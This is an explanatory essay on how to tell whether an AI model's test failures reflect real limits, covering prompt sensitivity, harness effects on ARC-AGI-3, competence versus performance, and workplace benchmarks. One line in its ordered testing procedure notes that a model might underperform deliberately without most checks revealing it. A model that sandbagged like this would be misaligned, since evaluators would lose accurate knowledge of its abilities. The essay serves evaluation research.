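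*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an added prompt instruction meant to stop models from giving overconfident medical answers. In one part of the study, the instruction appeared to make Gemini 3.5 Flash more overconfident when the main judge scored the answers, but less overconfident when a Claude Sonnet model scored the same answers. Because changing the judge reversed the result, the paper does not treat the apparent harm as real.

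### Stable averages can hide flips

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity comes largely from how researchers score answers. Their check with human markers supports this for average accuracy but less so for individual answers. The students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the model's answer was marked right depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond.

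Random sampling is unlikely to explain many of these flips, since the models always took the top-scoring token. But the templates for the mathematics questions differed in their worked examples as well as their wording.

Agreement under all 12 templates is a strict standard, like pass^k, so a model that rarely changes its result can still flip on many questions. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the questions flipped at least once, but the reported agreement implies that any two templates differed on only about 4%. Rewording a question once would therefore seldom have changed whether Gemma got it right, though rewording mattered more on harder benchmarks.

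*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four models that read microscope slides. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. A hospital's overall error rate might therefore stay the same even though a particular patient's diagnosis depended on how the doctor phrased the question.

### Evidence from newer models

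Hua and colleagues tested seven models, none of them at the frontier. Four were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were small, fast versions of closed models.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on questions from the US law school admission test. It compared three prompts: a bare question, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. No model's overall accuracy changed significantly across the 1,037 questions. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, which left few wrong answers for a better prompt to fix. But two small models that scored around 60% had much more room to improve, and their scores also moved by no more than 1.5 points.

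Ku's results also show how a small test can make a model appear sensitive to prompt wording. On a separate set of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53% with the bare question and 70% when asked to answer with only a letter. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of several rewordings lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points on average and GPT-5's by 5.7. Typing errors and similar damage to the text lowered both models' accuracy more. GPT-5 used only minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with its normal settings. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the worst results may have been bad luck.

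Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for more than 25% of the variance in the two closed models' results and about half in most open-weight models. If $q_i$ is the share of prompts with which the model gets question $i$ right, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of } q_i(1-q_i)}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

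These shares can be large even when a model's answers almost never depend on the prompt. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the questions right and gets the other 20% right with half of the prompts. The prompts then account for 56% of the variance. If the model always gets 98% right and only its answers to the other 2% depend on the prompt, the prompts still account for 51%.

#### Healthcare questions

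*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that small changes in phrasing make medical language models unsafe. The study tested five models on medical exam questions. The main score fell from about 99% with the original wording to 96% when words were replaced and to between 93% and 95% when sentences were restructured. The paper's conclusion calls this score accuracy, but the paper elsewhere defines it as the share of valid responses, so it is unclear how many of the lost points were wrong diagnoses. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are also too old for the results to show much about current ones.

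Some of the decline may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. One of Alkaeed's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) includes a non-medical example, in which a question asking for the city where the Blue and White Nile meet was reworded to ask for the "geographical location". Llama 3.1 no longer gave the expected answer, Khartoum, but the new question did not ask for a city.

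*PSF-Med* (2026) tested newer models on questions about medical images and found that rewording the questions flipped 19% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 23% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The researchers chose the 500 questions because rewording them had flipped many models' answers, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

In the study of overconfident medical answers, the average effect of the added instruction on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 varied much less with wording. On a subset of 80 cases, the instruction reduced overconfident answers by 29.4 points in its original wording and by 29.4 and 28.1 points in two paraphrases. Individual verdicts varied more, even when the prompts stayed the same. Across five runs with random sampling, all five verdicts agreed in only 68% of cases. A tester who had changed the wording between those runs could easily have attributed the differences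 to the wording.

### Reporting results over many prompts

Suppose that a tester puts five questions to a model with four prompts:

| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |

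The model's mean score is 65%, with 80% on the best prompt and 60% on the worst, a spread of 20 points. But it answers only one question in five correctly with every prompt, and only question 5 could show a limit of the model.

The mean estimates how well the model will do for people who phrase their requests in different ways, if the prompts resemble what those people would write. The spread shows how misleading a result from a single prompt could be. It tends to grow with the number of prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is about 3 standard deviations with ten prompts and about 5 with 100. A report should therefore give the number of prompts and the standard deviation as well.

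If one reasonable prompt reliably brings out right answers, failures with other prompts don't show that the model lacks the ability. But the best of many prompts may score well by luck. If 240 prompts all had a true accuracy of 50% and the tester tried each on 100 different questions, the best would score about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions. Counting a multiple-choice question as solved when any prompt gets it right is even riskier, because random guessing would then solve most questions.

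The worst case matters when someone needs to rely on the ability without controlling the wording. A company that puts every request into its own fixed template can choose a good one and mostly ignore the others, but people using a public chatbot word their requests in many ways. When wording varies like this, the share of questions that the model gets right with every prompt (20% in the table) is more informative than the accuracy of the worst single prompt (60%).

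Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best accuracy by one minus the gap between the best and the mean. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17%, for a combined score of 0.32. A model that scored 32% with every instruction would get the same combined score, but only Falcon 7B can do the task fairly well when given the right instruction. The combined score should therefore not replace the best and mean accuracies.

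Testers should also run each prompt more than once, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their judges, to separate the effect of wording from chance. They still need to try several prompts. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from the same data under two similar prompts. A model could return nearly the same list each time it was given one prompt, but a different list when given the other. But the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been following a real difference in the instructions.

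### Is sensitivity to wording a limit?

A failure that goes away with another reasonable wording is not a limit, by the definition of a limit. If a model answers glass in the first format and copper in the second, it has shown that it can answer the question, unless it guessed. On this view, sensitivity to wording is a reason to improve the test or the prompt, and is weak evidence of what the model can do.

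The other view treats giving the same answer to equivalent requests as itself an ability. We would doubt that a student understood electricity if their answer depended on whether the options had letters or numbers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, count stability under rewording as part of reliability, which they measure separately from ability. They note that a customer-service system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is no use for real customers. But their measure divides accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals, so it can miss changes in individual results that cancel out. Prompts 1 and 2 in the table would get a perfect score, even though their results differ on two of the five questions.

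Both views can be right, because they concern different abilities. A flip is evidence that the model can answer the question, but also that it does not handle equivalent requests alike. To call this inconsistency a limit, researchers would have to show that it persists whatever the set-up, and there is little evidence that it does. In Romanou and colleagues' tests with damaged text, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced the average loss of accuracy only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. But that was a single model with one way of reasoning, and the reasoning models Ku tested hardly changed on average. To settle the question, researchers would need to run each prompt repeatedly and count the flips, using current frontier models with their full reasoning and questions that the models do not already get almost entirely right.

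## Failures caused by the test set-up, and the steps from a failure to a limit

On a task with hundreds of steps, the harness determines what a model reads at every step after the initial prompt, including how much of its own earlier work it can see. In 2026, the choice of harness changed one frontier model's score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by almost 48 points. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, had designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how far AI still is from general intelligence, so people soon disagreed about which scores showed the models' own ability.

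### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games, described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). On each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. The prompt gives the reply format and little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules that the player should have learned earlier.

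The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the middle-ranked human tester among those who completed a level took $h$ actions and the model took $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one. Here is an invented game with five levels:

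| Level | Tester's actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 11% | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | not completed | 0% | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5/15 |

The model completed three of the game's five levels but scored only 12%. A low score can therefore result from using many more actions than the testers or from completing few levels. A model would score about 8% if it completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the testers, and 6.7% if it matched them on the first of five levels in every game and completed no others.

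A score of 100% is also higher than most people would get. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game and received the same instructions as the models. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers completed each one. On the 25 public games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 12 who tried another did.

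### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces to find out why two newer models had scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and they completed levels without learning from them. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule. ARC Prize treated all this as evidence of how the models reason.

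GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, which puzzled its developers because the same model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Most of the history was grids of 4,096 cells each, so the model could see only about the last 40 grids, while some levels take people about 50 actions.

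OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaces old history with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so either one could account for most of the gain.

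This result is not directly comparable with the official scores, which come from a separate set of 55 games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. It is unclear which set is harder, because the public games are easier according to the technical report but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy.

By September ARC Prize was running both kinds of set-up itself, on the same semi-private games. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, the provider adapter, uses each company's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and compacting history. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. OpenAI's launch announcement presented the higher figure as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Later models showed the same gap:

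| Model | Release or test date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the later figures come from ARC Prize's 4 December announcement of its 2026 results, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the listed score is the one with the adapter, so Claude's probably is too.

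The choice of harness also changes which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by 2 with the adapter.

Reasoning for longer partly made up for lost memory. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, the model scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. Of these settings, maximum cost the least with the standard harness, about $26,000 compared with $48,000 for medium, because the model needed fewer actions.

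### Did the early scores measure the models?

The main evidence that the early scores measured the harness comes from ARC Prize's own tests. Preserving the model's reasoning raised its score on the same games by 37 points. OpenAI, which raised the issue, had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize had no such interest when it ran GPT-6 Astra.

The models also improved a great deal, so lost memory can't account for the whole rise in scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without preserved reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in similar conditions two months earlier. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol solved far less than GPT-6 Astra later did. Measuring how much of the failure in March was due to lost memory would require running the March models with their reasoning preserved.

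ARC Prize had good reasons for choosing a neutral harness. People who build a harness can put their own intelligence into it, and the score then reflects their work as well as the model's. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. It had also hired researchers to build more general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. One of these, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* argues from this that scores with specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games, let alone to other tasks. The human testers had no briefing or outside tools, so a model with general intelligence shouldn't need them either.

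ARC Prize pointed out that people and models received identical information. That was true of the instructions, but the human testers could also remember why they had pressed a key. A person who forgot would have learned slowly too. The Duke harness complicates the argument further, because one of its main features let the model search its history with code. Some of the 97.1% may therefore have come from better memory, although memory plainly wasn't enough on the other game.

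Every version of the test uses some supporting software, since even the standard harness has to supply the earlier moves. The disagreement is over which software counts as part of the system being tested.

### Restoring memory or supplying a method

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". Under its current policy, ARC Prize uses its two harnesses to answer different questions and reports their results separately.

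Keeping a model's reasoning and compacting its history are permitted, because these settings contain nothing about puzzle games and would help with any long task, such as fixing a large program.

Schema, a harness from Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 38.3% with only its memory restored. The gap is somewhat inflated, because the team took games that scored below 80%, reran them at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Still, a gap of 57 points suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol could find the rules of most games if someone gave it a good method, though it doesn't show that the model would have thought of the method itself.

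Many harnesses mix memory and method. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The files serve as memory, but sorting what the agents learn into these categories is a method that a person chose. Frieder also used further training in one submission and credits the result to a combination of many choices.

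The result in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software team Strands Agents, is harder to classify. Claude Opus 5 played the 25 public games with a complete log of the boards and general tools for searching files and running code. It wrote 734 scripts and completed every level. Its official score on the semi-private games was 30.2%. The log restores the model's memory, and programmers give models tools like these every day, but the human testers had nothing like the log or the tools. The 99.95% is therefore a poor basis for comparing Opus 5 with a person who has only a keypad, though it is a reasonable guide to what the model can do with a computer.

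The line between memory and method also moves as models improve. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Schema had to require earlier models to do something close to this. The technical report had predicted that good ideas from harnesses would become part of the models themselves, as writing out intermediate steps had.

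One way to classify a doubtful harness is to try it on tasks its designers have never seen. A setting that only restores memory should help, or at least do no harm, on many kinds of long tasks, while a method devised for puzzle games may have no effect on other tasks.

### Competence and performance

The dispute over harnesses is partly about the difference between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance on one occasion. A student may pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because of panic. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) takes the distinction from Noam Chomsky and cites a 2020 paper by the psychologist Chaz Firestone. It defines competence for language models as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

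Millière and Rathkopf criticise researchers for applying the distinction between performance and competence in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds has memorised the answer, but they often treat a failure as evidence that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this a form of anthropocentric bias, because the conditions that let a person show an ability may not suit a model.

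*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are" and not "is". A tester can give the model the phrase and look up the probabilities of the two words, or quote the phrase in a question and ask which word is likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to answer a question about language. Looking up the probabilities generally gave results that were as good or better. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure to answer the question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They tested small models and versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so their results don't show what current models know.

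In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used the term "auxiliary task demand" for something a test requires in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf add two other things that can hide an ability. A model may be unable to do enough computation, for example when it must answer without writing out steps. Or one process inside a network may interfere with another, as when memorised answers disrupt a general method for addition that a small network has already learned.

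Comparisons with people are especially vulnerable to flaws in the test set-up. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

#### An excuse for every failure?

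If competence is defined by performance under ideal conditions, a model's defender could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf spell out two requirements that prevent this, both suggested by Hu and Frank's example. First, the extra demand blamed for the failure must lower performance, which an experiment can check by removing that demand. Second, the demand must be independent of the ability being tested, because otherwise the task would no longer test that ability once the demand was removed.

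The replay harness for ARC-AGI-3 fails the second requirement completely, since it leaves the model nothing to work out. Restoring the model's memory meets this requirement much better. It raised scores on the same games, and the technical report lists the abilities under test as exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, not managing without one's earlier reasoning. One could reply that deciding what to write down is part of learning a game. On that view, the standard harness is a harder test that combines learning with note-taking, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a model can be fairly good at both.

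The second requirement can be hard to apply. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", using an alphabet in scrambled order. The models did worse than with the normal alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, and that models did this badly without tools. Both sides could agree on the results and still disagree on whether tracking positions is part of the analogy.

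An explanation that blames the test set-up for a failure is worth taking seriously when it makes a prediction that could turn out false. If GPT-5.6 Sol had still scored 13.3% when it could keep its reasoning, lost memory would have been a bad explanation for its low score.

### How many failures are enough?

Repeating a test can show that success is rare, but never that it is impossible. With the same 5% threshold as before, the highest success rate that $n$ independent failures leave plausible is

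$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is rough for a handful of attempts and good for larger numbers:

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A model that has failed a task 20 times could still have a 14% success rate. That rate is close to useless if nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones. But if a program can check each answer, as with a computer-checked proof, even a 1% success rate is valuable, because 300 attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time.

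The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Another thousand games in a harness that discards reasoning would have measured GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in that harness more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how well it could play when its reasoning is kept. Suppose a tester tries five wordings in four harnesses, with 20 attempts at each combination, and the model fails all 400 times. Its average success rate is probably below 0.75%, but its rate in any one of the 20 combinations could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that upper bound to 3% for every combination would take 2,000 failed attempts in total.

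If a model fails 20 different questions once each, the 14% applies instead to its average over questions of that kind. The model might solve one such question in eight every time and never solve the others. ARC Prize runs each model only once. Luck affects the total score less because it covers 55 games, but a zero on any particular game is a single failure.

With hundreds of attempts, a player can also succeed by chance. ARC Prize calculates that random key presses complete the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts, which gives a 57% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. This is partly why first levels carry so little weight in the score.

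### An ordered procedure

To show that a failure is a limit, a tester has to rule out the other explanations. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because studying a network's internals is wasted effort if the answer key is wrong.

1. **Check the question and the scoring.** People should answer the question, and someone should read the model's failed replies. If the answer key is wrong or the scoring program rejects a correct reply, there is no failure to explain.
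2. **Repeat the test.** The number of attempts should depend on how low a success rate would still matter. An occasional success, beyond what guessing would produce, points to an unreliable ability.
3. **Reword the request.** Several prompts with the same meaning, each with repeated attempts, show whether the failure depends on the phrasing.
4. **Allow written steps and tools.** If written steps are enough, the model can do the task but not in a single pass. If it needs a calculator or a program, the success belongs to the model and the tool together.
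5. **Restore memory.** The model should have the reasoning and history that it would have in normal use. The tester should add no strategy at this stage.
6. **Add examples or training.** If a few worked examples are enough, the model probably had the ability and had not understood the task. If it needs thousands, the training may have created the ability.
7. **Compare people under the same conditions.** They should get the same instructions, practice, memory aids and number of attempts. If most people fail too, the failure does not separate the model from them.
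8. **Look for a mechanism.** A cause inside the network can show which other tasks should fail, and removing that cause should remove the failure. A method that people don't use is not in itself a defect. Millière and Rathkopf argue that what matters is how general the method is.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which most of these checks would not reveal.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% is a good test of the procedure because in July it seemed to show that the model couldn't learn unfamiliar games. The questions were sound, since at least two people had completed every game. The scoring penalised slow play heavily, but that wasn't the main reason for the low score, because in one public game no frontier model had got past the first level. ARC Prize had run the test only once and with one prompt, so the second and third checks are unresolved. The model could write out its reasoning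 before each move, but it had no tools.

Restoring the model's memory nearly tripled its score on the public games and let it complete all six levels of a game in which no model had got past the first level. This is enough to reject the claim that it couldn't learn such games. Schema's method then raised its score to 95.4%, so much of what it still lacked was a good approach to the task.

OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35 points below that average when its reasoning was discarded, and 10 points below when its reasoning was preserved. The model seems to have learned somewhat less efficiently than the average tester, which is a much weaker conclusion than the one readers might draw from the 7.8%.

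The lost-memory explanation concerns the harness, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports looking inside the network for the cause of the remaining gap. Five weeks after OpenAI published its experiment, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, so whatever held GPT-5.6 Sol back was not a limit of language models in general.

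## Whether failures on tests predict failures in real work

Even a failure that passes every check in that procedure may not matter outside the test. A model that can't count the r's in "strawberry" could still be a good copy editor, because editors rarely count letters and can use a program when they need to. But a model that misjudges positions in a drawing would be a poor assistant to an architect. How much a limit matters depends on which jobs need the missing ability and whether there is a way around it, and a probe shows neither. Several teams have instead given models whole jobs and recorded where they fail.

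### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The model receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

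When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name reached 41.3% in November, or about 99 projects.

Some of the early rise, from 2.5% to 15.8%, came from better harnesses. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The later jump is more likely to reflect the model, because the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, scored only 17.9% in Anthropic's comparison.

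Such work can be hard to check. In one failed project, the brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was bare and misshapen. A client would discover this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. The Center's explanation is that judging these projects takes skill with professional software, which the judge lacks, as do the models doing the projects.

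Models were no less successful on projects in the index that had taken professionals longer, and if anything they were slightly more successful. The July models couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a system does hard tasks well and fails some easy ones.

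### Everyday tasks

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested models on more ordinary work. They grouped over 10 million requests to personal assistants by similarity, and developers built 100 tasks from the most common groups. A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a workspace of about 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and some outdated records. On 90 of the tasks, a model judges each attempt against a list of criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The other ten are graded with program tests.

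*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that the benchmark started with 53,100 runs of 12 models. A December revision extended it to 84,600 runs of 19 models. The highest average stayed at 62.5%, for GPT-6 Astra.

In one task, the assistant has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one place as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, so a probe that scored only the choice would have put the models at 98%. Only 220 attempts passed. Most of the others, 518, failed solely because they did not name the files that supported the choice, which the request had asked for. Whether this counts as failing the job depends on the user. Someone who wants dinner would be happy with the answer, but an accountant who has to justify a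 payment needs the sources. Koc concludes that finding information, reasoning about it and carrying it into the final answer are different abilities.

GPT-6 Astra's failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. If it had a 62.5% chance of passing on every attempt, it would pass at least one of three attempts on 95% of tasks and all three on 24%. It actually did so on 75.1% and 48.8%. The tasks it failed all three times, about a quarter of the total, are good places to look for limits, although three failures in a row are weak evidence by themselves.

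The judge is a further source of error. When people graded a sample of the same criteria, they agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Because work must meet every criterion to pass, even a low rate of wrongful fails has a large effect. If a judge wrongly failed a criterion that had been met 2% of the time, flawless work with eight criteria would fail about 15% of the time. The safety results are even less certain. Of the attempts that got everything else right, the judge failed 11.2% on a safety criterion, for instance for revealing private information. But people confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety fails they checked and rejected 3 of the judge's 84 safety passes, so the true rate could be a good deal lower or higher.

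#### Two kinds of work, two rankings

Three of the models have scores on both benchmarks:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 62.5% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by more than 15 points on the everyday tasks in ShellBench, but the two are only about one project apart on freelance work. Reasoning effort does not explain this, because GPT-6 Astra still leads on ShellBench by 11 points when both models use their highest setting. Harnesses may explain some of it, since changing the harness shifts ShellBench scores by about as much as switching among the top five models. The simplest explanation is that the jobs need different abilities. ShellBench mostly tests reading documents and remembering what the user asked for, while many of the freelance projects depend on how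 things look or sound. If so, no single probe could predict how well a model does at work in general, and researchers would have to specify which kind of work they mean.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the jobs staff give them every day, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's main estimates of how often agents finished without human help. The estimates were 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

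They also did worse on longer tasks:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This differs from the freelance projects, where length made no difference. The likely reason is that OpenAI's tasks come from one field, so longer ones mostly contain more of the same kind of work. The freelance projects are more varied, so a three-hour animation and a ten-hour spreadsheet differ in much more than length.

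The gap between 79% and 25% is a jagged profile only in a loose sense. A new employee might also find it easier to watch a training run than to write serving code, so the gap alone doesn't show that agents fail at things people find easy. The success rates also depend on how researchers use the agents. Researchers probably hand over tasks they expect an agent to finish, which would raise the rates, but when they step in early they turn a possible success into a failure. The figures therefore don't measure the most that agents can do. They do show that a single average would mislead anyone planning work. A manager who knew only that agents finish 46% of shorter tasks would trust them too much with serving code and too little with monitoring.

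### How people generalise from one failure

Most people who decide where to use a model have no such figures, so they guess from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people a question and whether a respondent had got it right, then asked how likely the same respondent was to get another question right. They collected almost 19,000 such judgements across 79 subjects and tasks. People generalised consistently enough that a program could learn to predict how their beliefs would change, and they changed their beliefs more after a wrong answer than after a right one. But their beliefs about language models were often wrong.

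The researchers then worked out what happens when people use a model only where they trust it. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $c$. Using the model pays if the chance $p$ of a right answer satisfies

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, people should use the model only where they are at least 90% sure it is right. The model's accuracy on the questions people feel safe giving it then matters much more than its average accuracy. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on these questions when mistakes were very harmful. People put little trust in a small model that fails obviously, but after a large model answers some questions well, they trust it with others that seem similar, and it gets some of those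 wrong.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* the same year, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested how well human ideas of difficulty predict models' errors. They had people rate the difficulty of questions from five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. Models made more errors on the questions people found harder, but they weren't completely reliable even on the easiest ones. The larger, more heavily trained models tended to give a wrong answer where earlier ones had avoided the question, and people who checked the answers accepted many wrong ones.

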